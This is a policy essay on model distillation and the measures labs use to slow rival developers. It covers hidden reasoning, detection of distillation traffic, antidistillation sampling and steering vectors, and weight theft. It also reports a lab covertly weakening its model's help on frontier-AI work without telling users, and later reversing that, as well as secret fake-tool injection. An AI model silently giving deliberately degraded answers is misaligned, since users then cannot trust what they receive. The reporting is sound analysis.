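Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that delaying or restricting the release of models such as Mythos would cause a "temporary setback" for developers that have come to rely on distillation. On this view, independent companies such as Moonshot and MiniMax would suffer more than large technology companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which have plenty of data from their own products.

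Withholding a model prevents distillation more reliably than banning particular users. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market in which resellers supply Claude to Chinese students, programmers and companies, then sell records of their conversations to model developers. A follower can therefore get a released model's answers without opening an account. Uren thinks the US export controls briefly imposed on Fable and Mythos probably would have stopped Chinese distillation, but only because they kept almost everyone else from using the models too.

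A lab can also let followers acquire some of its internal model's ability by training a cheaper model on the internal model's answers and selling access to it, as OpenBrain does with Agent-3-mini in *AI 2027*. Followers can then distil the cheaper model, but how much they gain depends on how much of the internal model's ability it acquired. For example, R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from it scored 55.5%. A follower with access only to the Qwen model would have to train on the weaker model's answers.

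## Restrictions that stop short of withholding

A lab that sells a model can still try to limit what followers learn from it. Most such restrictions aim to keep followers from training on the model's answers. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also limited how much the model would help customers build frontier models, the use a lab has most reason to keep for itself.

### Hidden reasoning

A student model learns far more from a teacher model's written reasoning than from its final answers alone, so labs no longer show their models' full reasoning. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI gives customers only summaries of its o-series models' reasoning, and that Anthropic did the same with Claude 4. Many providers have also stopped providing token probabilities.

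*DistillGuard* (2026) compares nine ways of changing a model's output to hinder distillation. Only removing the reasoning did much to hinder the student model, and only on tasks that need reasoning. Removing it also cut the teacher's own accuracy in mathematics from 78.4% to 12.6%, a drop large enough to suggest that the teacher had to answer without first working through the problem. A lab can avoid this loss by letting the model reason but showing customers only the answer. The answers are then just as good, but customers can't check the steps.

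A student model can still learn something from summaries of a teacher's reasoning, and followers try to recover the rest. Anthropic says Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning in a later phase of its campaign. *The Distillation Game* cites researchers who trained a separate model to rebuild detailed reasoning from summaries and answers. This takes a follower extra work, and the student is then trained on steps that the teacher may never have taken.

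### Contracts, identity checks and volume limits

Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models. This doesn't affect most customers, though some object on principle. In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng compares the ban to Microsoft barring people from using its tools to write competing software. The terms have not been very effective, since every campaign Anthropic reported broke them. They mainly restrain companies that respect contracts and are subject to American courts.

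Anthropic also refuses to sell Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. After the February campaigns, it tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters had used most, so honest students and founders now face those checks too. Followers have gained access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. Identity checks also do nothing to stop the trade in conversation records, because the people who held those conversations were genuine customers.

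Limits on volume have a similar weakness. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February came from about 24,000 accounts, or roughly 670 per account. A programmer who uses Claude every day could pass that number in a few months. At the same rate, a follower would need only about 1,200 accounts to collect 800,000 examples, the number DeepSeek used to train its small Qwen students. A limit low enough to prevent this would also cut off many paying customers.

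### Detecting distillation traffic

Labs therefore look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic gives the example that one prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data. Anthropic also uses software to look for prompts meant to make Claude write out its reasoning.

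When a lab detects a campaign, it can ban the accounts and warn others. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other labs, cloud providers and authorities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to exchange information for this purpose, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Sharing matters because a follower that one lab blocks can move to another, as Z.ai did when Fable 5's safeguards hindered it.

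The harm to honest customers depends on how often the software mistakes them for distillers. A company that runs one prompt over thousands of documents can look much like a distiller. Resellers make the distinction harder by mixing distillation requests with ordinary ones.

Detection has not stopped the largest campaigns. The number of exchanges Anthropic counted rose sharply between February and September, though better detection may explain part of the increase. These exchanges had already taken place when Anthropic counted them, so the follower had the answers.

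### Answers altered to teach less

Researchers have also tried to alter a model's answers so that they remain useful to readers but are less useful for training another model, called the student. The best-known method is antidistillation sampling (ADS), from 2025. Before the original model generates each token, ADS uses a small stand-in for the student to estimate which tokens would harm the student's training, and makes the original model more likely to choose them.

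*The Distillation Game* tests ADS against a cheaper method called product of experts, which also uses a stand-in student. If T(v) is the probability that the teacher gives to token v and P(v) is the stand-in's, the altered teacher chooses v with a probability proportional to

T(v)^(1−γ) · P(v)^γ

where γ sets the strength of the defence. In an invented case with two possible tokens, suppose the teacher gives the first a probability of 80% and the stand-in gives it 10%. With γ at 0.65, the altered teacher chooses it only 28% of the time. The method thus suppresses the choices on which the teacher differs most from a weaker model, because a student probably has most to learn from those.

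The experiment used grade-school mathematics problems and two kinds of student model. An ordinary student gives every answer equal weight in training, while a selective student gives more weight to the answers that seem to help it most.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Ordinary student | Selective student | Time to write answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| ADS | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
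| Product of experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

ADS lowers the ordinary student's score by 23 points but the selective student's by only 5. To achieve that 5-point reduction, the lab would have to accept about 5 points less accuracy from its own model and almost three times the response time. Commercial labs are unlikely to accept that for all their customers.

Libon and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a different way. They argue that nobody can judge whether a defence works without specifying how many requests the attacker can make, how many different prompts it has and which API features it can use. Small, realistic changes to these assumptions reversed the conclusion about whether ADS works.

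In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) use a second model to rewrite the teacher's reasoning before the customer gets it. They report that this lowers students' accuracy by up to 61.3% and often improves the teacher's. But *The Distillation Game* examined their published training data and found that the rewriting had cut the median length of the reasoning from 240 words to two. The student trained on this data solved 8.6% of the problems, not far above the 3% solved by a similar student trained only on final answers. The method seems to work largely because it removes the reasoning, which a lab can do without a second model.

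Rewriting can also plant a watermark, a hidden pattern that a student model picks up in training and the lab can later test for. Ma and colleagues say they can detect it with almost no false alarms. A watermark could give a lab better evidence than its own account logs, but it does not slow the follower down.

A lab could alter answers only for accounts it suspects, leaving most customers unaffected. In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) alter answers with steering vectors, which are sets of numbers added to a model's internal activity as it writes. Each vector is the average difference between the model's activity when it answers in an odd style, such as heavy jargon or a false start followed by a correction, and when it answers in a plain one. Adding the vector pushes the model towards the odd style. The style varies between requests, so a follower can't easily filter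 it out. In their experiments, student models trained on the altered answers consistently learned less, and the method needed little extra computation.

Ngo and Chattopadhyay prefer giving suspected distillers worse answers to banning them, because the follower keeps paying for data that it later finds to be of little use. However, they assume that the lab already has a reliable way to identify distillers, and they do not test one. A wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it.

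Most of these experiments used small models and school mathematics, so they show little about what would happen with a large developer collecting long programming sessions. Labs have tried some alterations in practice. Libon and colleagues report that leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, contained a defence that secretly adds descriptions of fake tools to the model's instructions. A student model trained on records of those sessions would presumably learn to call tools that don't exist.

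### Claude Fable 5 and AI research

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it said in the system card that the model would give weaker help with frontier language-model development, such as building pretraining pipelines or infrastructure for training across many machines, and designing AI chips. Willison (2026) quotes the original passage. Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness by changing the user's prompt, applying steering vectors or using a small set of extra weights trained for the purpose, without telling the user. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

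The limit was narrower than some reports implied. It was not designed to cover language-model research in general, and Anthropic says it should not affect most AI development or research. But a researcher whose work came close to the listed subjects could not tell whether a poor answer was deliberate.

Protests began within hours, and *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) includes several. Nathan Lambert, the open-model researcher, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it strengthened the argument that labs use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Anthropic apologised the next day and replaced the hidden limits with visible ones.

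| | Original version | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Frontier language-model development | The same |
| In Anthropic's apps | Fable 5 answers, less effectively | Opus 4.8, an older model, answers |
| Through the API | Fable 5 answers, less effectively | Anthropic refuses the request, unless the developer has chosen a fallback model |
| What the user learns | Nothing | Which model answered, or the reason for the refusal |

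In a statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic said it had hidden the limits because users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust enough takes time. A hidden safeguard, it said, can be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests. Goldman reports that a spokesperson warned users to expect more false positives under the new system. Honest researchers could now be certain which model they were using, though they may have faced more refusals. Followers benefited too, because they could take a refused request to another lab, whereas they might have relied on a deliberately weak answer.

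Customers still cannot use Fable 5 to develop frontier models. Willison thought Anthropic should have dropped the whole category. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the secrecy a serious mistake but defended the restriction, whether Anthropic's motive was safety, competition or both.

Anthropic's stated reason is that its model could speed up other developers who build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. Anthropic had not given this reason for holding back Mythos Preview. The card also has a section on the original limits, which it calls "competitive use safeguards". The policy openly aims to avoid helping other developers advance, and a longer lead would be a natural result, though neither the stated reason nor the section's wording proves a commercial motive.

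Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, raised the strongest objection. He argued that Anthropic uses its best model for its own frontier research while refusing that help to others, so the frontier keeps advancing and power becomes more unequal. If the aim is to slow AI development, restraining followers does little when the leader does not slow down. The policy makes more sense if the main danger comes from careless followers.

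This restriction comes closer than any other to reserving the model's help with AI research for the lab while still selling the model. Anthropic's researchers can use the model for that work, while followers get Opus 4.8 instead. The lab keeps nearly all its revenue because the limits affect so little traffic. Full withholding would deny followers the same help, but it would also end sales to everyone else.

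Anthropic probably gained little from these limits in June 2026. They denied followers only the difference between Fable 5's research help and the best they could get elsewhere, including from OpenAI. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, was not close to replacing its researchers and had not produced a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. The same limits would matter far more on a model that could do most of a researcher's work. The limits also don't stop a follower from distilling Fable 5's general programming skill, which is useful in AI research, though Anthropic has separate software to detect distillation attempts.

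### Full access for vetted users

Anthropic restricted access to the same model's other sensitive capabilities. Fable 5 passes flagged requests about hacking or biology to Opus 4.8, while vetted partners with access to Mythos 5 face no such limits in their field. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists access to the model's biology capabilities.

In the fields a lab reserves, restricted release denies a follower almost as much as withholding the model would. It denies the follower very little elsewhere, because Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 wherever Fable 5's safeguards don't intervene. The lab can choose how many fields to reserve, but it loses some sales with each one it adds.

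The restrictions mostly hinder biologists and security specialists who lack special access, as well as independent testers. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* concludes that the safeguards make it impossible to measure the model's abilities directly.

Vetting has worked better than the other restrictions, in that Anthropic has reported no attempts to distil Mythos 5. Vetting does not protect against theft, however. Anthropic acknowledges that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's unrestricted biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. Withholding the model from customers would not remove that danger either.

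### Government measures in 2026

American officials spent much of the year condemning distillation and proposing penalties. In April the administration promised to crack down on foreign companies that exploit American models, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026). Three security agencies issued their joint advisory in September.

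Representative Bill Huizenga proposed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models, and to consider sanctioning them or adding them to the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. The Straits Times reported that the draft also encouraged a government-supported centre where companies could share information about distillation. The House committee on China wanted to go further and refer cases to the Justice Department for possible prosecution.

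In October, lawmakers from both parties proposed a milder bill, under which NIST, the federal standards agency, would develop guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). In a joint report the following month, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models. It recommended more sharing of threat information and penalties for illicit extraction.

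Huizenga's bill had apparently not become law by 15 November, when Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. She also called for blacklisting the Chinese labs involved, which suggests the government had not yet widely used that penalty against distillation. The October bill was then only weeks old. So for now, the labs are mainly responsible for enforcement.

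Blacklisting a follower would limit what American companies may sell to it. Losing chips and services might slow the follower more than losing model answers, which it could still get from resellers and sellers of conversation records. Blacklisting could also provoke retaliation. China promised "countermeasures" if the United States used the accusations to contain its AI industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

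### Comparison with full withholding

A restriction can have the same effect on followers as a short hold. In the earlier invented example, a follower with access to a new model needs five months to match it, and one without access needs nine. If hidden reasoning makes the first method take a month longer, then

full lag = the smaller of (holding time + 5 + 1) and 9 months

With no holding time, the full lag is six months, the same as if the lab had held the model for one month without hiding anything, but the lab can sell the model from the first day. Outsiders can also see the delay more easily, because the public lag rises from five months to six, whereas a one-month hold would have left it at five. As with a hold, the delay can't exceed four months.

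Nobody has measured how long any real restriction delays followers, so the ranking below is a rough judgement based on evidence of how well each has held up.

| Measure | Likely delay to followers | Commercial cost to the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning | Modest | Small |
| Limits on frontier AI research | Small in 2026, larger with better models | Small, apart from lost trust |
| Detection and shared indicators | Modest at best | Small if false alarms are rare |
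| Restricted release of a few abilities | Large for those abilities | Moderate |
| Altered answers for everyone | Small | Large |
| Contracts, regional bans, identity checks, volume limits | Small | Small to moderate |
| Full withholding | Up to the time that access would save | All sales of the model |

Hiding a model's reasoning and limiting its use for AI research delay followers the most relative to their cost. Regional bans, identity checks and strict volume limits mostly burden honest customers, because a well-funded follower can pay someone else to get the model's answers. These measures may still slow smaller developers, who can't afford a network of resellers.

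A lab that hides its model's reasoning from every customer doesn't have to identify followers, but they still get the model's answers. Withholding the model denies them the answers too, and it frees the chips that would have served customers. A lab that relies on research limits instead has to distinguish frontier development from ordinary programming, and the two overlap a great deal. If the limits are narrow, followers can get much of the help they want by presenting their requests as routine engineering, but wider limits start to turn away the programmers who pay for the model.

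## How followers catch up without access to the leader's model

When a lab withholds a model, followers cannot use it or train on its answers. They can still copy the ideas behind it, hire people who worked on it, steal it, or make the same advance through their own research. Secrecy slows most of these routes, though hardly anyone has measured by how much. The best evidence comes from two breakthroughs that outsiders reimplemented within months.

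### AlphaFold 2 and o1

In late 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, in a competition called CASP14 and won by a wide margin. It didn't publish the full method until 15 July 2021, the same day that a small team of academics published a similar program, RoseTTAFold. According to Epoch AI's essay on developers with little compute, the team had known the outline of AlphaFold 2's design, but not its exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it.

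RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of how closely a predicted protein shape matches the real one, against 90% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI roughly estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much computing power to train. Outsiders reached most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy in about seven months, using an outline of DeepMind's method and without access to the model. The remaining gap may come from the details DeepMind withheld or from the smaller training run.

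OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, and several other labs had reasoning models within months. DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1's announcement. R1 used perhaps a tenth of o1's training compute, though Epoch AI's figure for o1 is a guess. The essay also repeats a rumour that Anthropic reimplemented the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1.

The o1 case is weaker evidence about withholding because OpenAI sold access to the model while keeping its weights, training method and full reasoning secret. DeepSeek's first version did not fully catch up, since open-weight models took eight and a half months to match o1-preview on the tests Cloutier and colleagues ran.

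### What an announcement tells followers

When a lab announces a breakthrough, as DeepMind and OpenAI both have, its rivals learn that it is possible and put their effort into repeating it. Epoch AI compares this effect to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed once one had done it.

A lab's announcements help most when a follower can run few experiments. For example, a follower might have five promising lines of research, each needing two months of its whole experimental budget. If it divides the budget evenly, each takes ten months. If a lab announces results that point clearly to one, the follower can put its whole budget into that line and finish in two months. Real announcements are usually vaguer, but even a list of test scores shows which abilities have improved and by how much.

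If a lab stays silent, followers don't get this hint. They keep aiming at the best public model and may not know how far behind they are. They also start imitating later. Suppose a follower needs seven months from the announcement, as the AlphaFold imitators did. If the lab announces a model as soon as it starts using it internally, the follower catches up seven months after that first use. If the lab waits six months to announce it, the follower catches up after thirteen months, unless it hears of the model earlier or finds the method independently.

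*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) offers a theoretical reason to expect secrecy to slow followers. In its model of how records are broken, competitors who can't see the best solution can't make small improvements to it, so they have to rely on rarer, larger leaps. The paper applies this to frontier AI only by analogy, so it gives no estimate in months. The analogy fits best when a lab hides its methods, which it can do even while it sells the model.

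### Ideas that leave with employees

Researchers talk to friends at other companies and change jobs. Yao Shunyu, for example, worked for OpenAI before he became Tencent's chief AI scientist (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). A researcher who moves cannot bring the withheld model but knows roughly what it can do and which approaches failed.

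The law gives labs limited protection against losing know-how when employees leave. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that trade secret law does not cover an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience. Under that law, a lab can sue someone who takes documents, but it can't stop a former employee from using general expertise in a new job. A lab can tell fewer people about its best methods, but this somewhat hinders its own research because colleagues can't build on results they don't know about.

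Higher pay helps the leaders recruit researchers. Epoch AI puts junior research salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the gap remains about twofold after adjusting for living costs. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

Leaders also learn from followers. DeepSeek has published several methods for saving compute, which any frontier lab can adopt. If followers publish while leaders keep their own methods secret, leaders can use followers' ideas without helping them catch up.

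Epoch AI doubts that such spillovers could make up for a tenfold gap in compute. It cites an economic estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. Market value is a poor measure of AI capability, so the estimate only suggests that other companies' research helps a firm without replacing its own.

### Training time and computing power

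A follower that learns exactly how a leader built its model still has to train its own. Epoch AI assumes, for illustration, that this takes about three months, during which the leader moves further ahead. A follower that can improve an existing model may need less time, but some delay remains even if the leader publishes everything except the weights.

Before its final training run, a follower has to find out what works with its own data and chips. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that companies still have to run experiments when they borrow ideas. Some of that compute could also be going to original research.

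This stage is slow because followers have less compute than the leader. Epoch AI's essay assumes the gap is about tenfold. Suppose the leader used one month of its total compute on the experiments behind a model, and the final training run takes everyone three months.

| Follower's compute | Repeats every experiment | Knows enough to skip nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the leader's | 4 months | 3.1 months |
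| A tenth of the leader's | 13 months | 4 months |

In this invented case, secrecy about methods delays the rival with ample compute by less than a month and the rival with little compute by nine months. Secrecy and a shortage of compute therefore reinforce each other, and a lab that hides its methods hurts open-weight developers more than it hurts other frontier labs.

Real followers fall somewhere between the two columns. They can run smaller experiments, and a shortage of compute encourages them to look for efficient methods. A leader may also avoid a risky design because a failed run would cost it much more. Still, Epoch AI points out that many of the most notable advances came from developers with a lot of compute. For example, Google developed the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, and OpenAI developed reasoning models.

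In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure how much proprietary methods matter. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They divided the differences in scores among training compute, progress shared by the whole field, company-specific methods, and features of individual models.

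At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of performance. The compute used for the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while shared progress in methods had the same effect as only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Companies' own methods mattered more for small models, where some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. Across the samples, which company built the model accounted for 14–34% of the differences in scores.

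This suggests that secret methods can help a lab sell a cheap model more than they help it stay ahead. But the data end when reasoning models were still new. The study measures compute as model size multiplied by the amount of training text, which probably misses much of the reinforcement learning that matters now. Its company effect also includes access to good teacher models, so the study cannot separate a developer's own ideas from what it learned through distillation.

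If a leader's private methods have since become more important, followers would catch up more slowly. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with modest budgets approach the frontier. It acknowledges that proprietary progress could slow them substantially, but in its framework they still catch up in the long run, as long as some progress continues to reach everyone. Catching up eventually may not help a follower much if the leader needs only a year or two to automate its research.

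The gap in training compute was still large in late 2026. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports estimates that the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and that no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because of export controls and the time China needs to expand its own chip production. Chinese developers can ease the shortage by renting computing power abroad or buying smuggled chips.

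### Theft of weights

Stealing the weights is the only route that avoids the training run altogether. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, defines five security levels according to the kind of attacker a lab at each level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the lab could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
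| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and malicious insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

Withholding a model gives followers more reason to steal its weights. When a model is on sale, followers can get much of its benefit by paying for access. If the lab keeps the model internal, theft may be the only way to get it, and the model is probably better than anything on the market. A thief could immediately use it for research and train its own models on the stolen model's full token probabilities, which no API provides.

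Withholding a model also leaves fewer opportunities to steal its weights, because the lab can store them on fewer machines and give fewer people access. Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and in March 2023 someone leaked the weights. Developers soon built a family of models on them, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts. A lab that gives no outsiders a copy avoids that kind of leak, but hackers or its own staff could still steal or leak the weights.

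Stealing the leader's weights would probably shorten the open-weight lag only indirectly, because publishing them would expose the theft. A thief with enough chips to run the stolen model could instead use it to build and publish a better model of its own.

### Followers that restrict their own models

A follower that catches up may keep its weights secret, although the discussion so far has assumed that it publishes them. Suppose three followers match a withheld model after nine, ten and twelve months. The open-weight lag is nine months if all three publish their weights, but twelve if the two fastest don't, even though the leader does the same thing in both cases.

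Alibaba already keeps some of its best models closed. It launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 without publishing the weights, though it had published those of earlier Qwen flagships, according to Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). Epoch AI dates the practice to mid-2024, saying that Alibaba has since opened most of its models but kept the best ones closed. The company still publishes smaller models, such as Qwen4-35B-A3B (TechNode, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*, 2026).

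DeepSeek adopted formal conditions for publishing weights in December. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes three tiers.

| Tier | Capability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight models | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight models, but below the frontier | Further analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
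| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval and written evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek separately assesses the risks of cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and it must test any model it plans to publish with the safeguards of its online service removed. The company says it remains committed to open weights, and its release policy does not forbid publishing a frontier model.

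DeepSeek can compare its models only with those it can test or read about. If the leaders kept their best models secret, DeepSeek's next model would look closer to the frontier and might face the strictest tier of conditions sooner.

Other developers have imposed narrower limits. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of recent models, which lengthens the lag in hacking but not necessarily in other abilities. According to the investor Tunguz, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, but its licence requires hosting companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a Z.ai security review before using the model commercially. Most people can still download the model, so the licence has little effect on the lag.

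The Chinese government may force developers to keep more models closed. In August, Webster (2026) thought the government had not yet decided how to balance openness against control (*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). On 16 October, the Commerce Ministry proposed requiring export licences for the core technology of large models, including their weights. According to ChinaTalk, the rule would apply to any model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten.

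The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that China's draft rule exempts technology already in the public domain and promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. ChinaTalk notes that the exemption gives companies a reason to release large models before the rule is final. The proposal could therefore shorten open-weight models' lag in the short term.

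Some followers also have a strong commercial reason to keep publishing. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it launched Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing power to serve them. Open weights let other companies run the model on their own hardware, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. A follower with plenty of chips, such as Alibaba, needs this help less.

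### Access and compute

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances both through its own research and through diffusion, meaning knowledge that spreads from the leader:

follower's monthly progress = own research + 0.106 × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

Each month, diffusion closes about a tenth of the gap. The follower starts six months behind, and its own research initially provides 19% of its progress. The table shows how long the follower needs to catch a leader that has stopped advancing. Gan reports the 12-month and 4.4-month figures, and the other two follow from the same equation.

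| Follower's research speed at equal capability | Diffusion | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 13% of the leader's | Full | 12 months |
| 13% of the leader's | Half | About 15 months |
| 13% of the leader's | None | About 20 months |
| Equal to the leader's, with the same compute | None | 4.4 months |

In Gan's model, cutting off diffusion entirely adds about eight months. Withholding a model would add less, because papers, departing staff and older models would still spread knowledge. A follower with the leader's compute would catch up quickly even without learning anything from the leader. These results are illustrative. Gan fitted the model to the 12 months, a figure taken from a scenario, so the result cannot confirm it.

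Measuring the routes separately would be better. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) suggests that future modeling use separate rates for leakage, theft, independent development and foreign release, but good estimates of those rates do not seem to exist.

Followers were about six months behind the leaders in 2026 even though they could use most of the leaders' models soon after release, so lack of access can explain little of that lag. Most of it probably comes from the time needed to train a new model and from the shortage of compute, which slows experiments and limits the size of training runs. Withholding models would lengthen the lag, probably by a few months for each model if followers still knew what to aim for, and by more if the leaders also managed to keep their methods and results secret.

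## How research done by an internal model could widen the lead

A lab can also widen its lead by using a withheld model to speed up its own research. Losing access to a model delays followers by a limited number of months, but a lab with a better research assistant than anyone else pulls further ahead every month. By late 2026, AI had probably come close to doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Most of that speed-up would have happened whether or not the company sold its models, so little of it came from withholding them.

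### A simple model of the gap

Let m be the leader's research multiplier and f the follower's. Measure the gap between them in months of ordinary progress, meaning progress at the pace developers would keep up without AI help. In t months the leader makes m × t months' worth of progress and the follower f × t, so

gap after t months = initial gap + (m − f) × t

To reach the point where the leader now stands, the follower needs the gap divided by f.

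Releasing the model raises f, because followers can then use it in their own research. In the illustrative example below, the gap starts at 4 months, the leader's multiplier is 3, and six months pass.

| | Lab withholds the model | Lab releases the model |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's multiplier (f) | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Gap after six months | 4 + 1.5 × 6 = 13 | 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 7 |
| Time the follower needs to cover it | 13 ÷ 1.5 = 8.7 months | 7 ÷ 2.5 = 2.8 months |

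The leader's multiplier is 3 in both columns because the lab uses the model for research either way. Withholding adds 6 months to the gap, which is six months times the difference between the follower's two multipliers, so the increase does not depend on m.

The example also shows that an ordinary measurement of the lag can miss a growing lead. At the end of the six months without a release, the follower's best model matches the one the leader had 4.3 months earlier. An observer who could test both developers' best models would report a lag of 4.3 months, hardly more than at the start. But the follower will need 8.7 months to match the leader's current model, because the leader made that progress at twice the follower's speed.

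### Weaker assumptions

The simple model treats all progress as research that AI can speed up, which exaggerates the effect if only half of progress comes from algorithms, as *AI 2027* assumes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that roughly support this split. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, and estimates of yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency range from threefold to tenfold, so algorithms would account for about 40% to 60% of total progress. If the share is half, a multiplier of 3 only doubles the leader's overall pace. The follower's pace is 1.25 without the leader's model and 1.75 with it, so withholding the model adds 3 months to the gap, half as much as before.

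Experiments also take time, and the speed-ups people quote often describe only how much faster staff write code. Suppose the multipliers in the example apply only to thinking and programming, and that 40% of research time goes on experiments that AI can't shorten. The leader's true multiplier is then

1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 3) = 1.67

By the same formula, the follower gets 1.25 without the model and 1.56 with it, so withholding adds less than two months. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. Anthropic met this limit when Claude began to write most of the company's code and human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

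A follower with few chips probably spends more of its time waiting for experiments to run. If experiments take up 70% of its research time, access to the model raises its multiplier only from 1.11 to 1.22, which adds well under a month of progress over half a year. A shortage of compute therefore makes it harder for a follower to benefit from a better research assistant, even if the leader sells it one. These figures assume that AI does not make experiments more efficient, for example by picking the promising ones. Researchers have tried to estimate how far extra labour can substitute for experimental compute, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

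Ideas also get harder to find as a field advances. In Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled each year. Effort has had to keep growing just to hold the pace of improvement steady. On this view, a lab that triples its effort once, with AI help, improves its algorithms three times as fast at first, then slows down as it uses up the easier ideas. Its algorithms end up three times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. This gives the lab a lead of one year of ordinary algorithmic progress, and the lead then stops growing.

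If followers have to find their own ideas, the same calculation gives the follower about 4.4 months without the model and 10 months with it. Withholding the model could then add at most 5.6 months to the lead, however long it lasted, and would have added 3.3 months after six months.

The remaining assumption instead understates how much withholding widens the gap. In the simple model, serving customers doesn't slow the lab's research, but customers use chips that could run experiments or more copies of the AI model. If selling the AI model cut the leader's multiplier from 3 to 2.7, withholding it would add 7.8 months to the gap instead of 6, though the lab would also lose the revenue. Labs seem to find research uses for spare chips. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August 2026, it used 59.2% less computing power on them the following week, but other models took up about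 85% of the difference. These figures, from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), cover only one kind of training.

| Change to the simple model | Gap if the lab withholds | Gap if the lab releases | Months that withholding adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 7 | 6 |
| Only half of progress comes from algorithms | 8.5 | 5.5 | 3 |
| Experiments take 40% of research time | 6.5 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| Ideas get harder to find | 8.6 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
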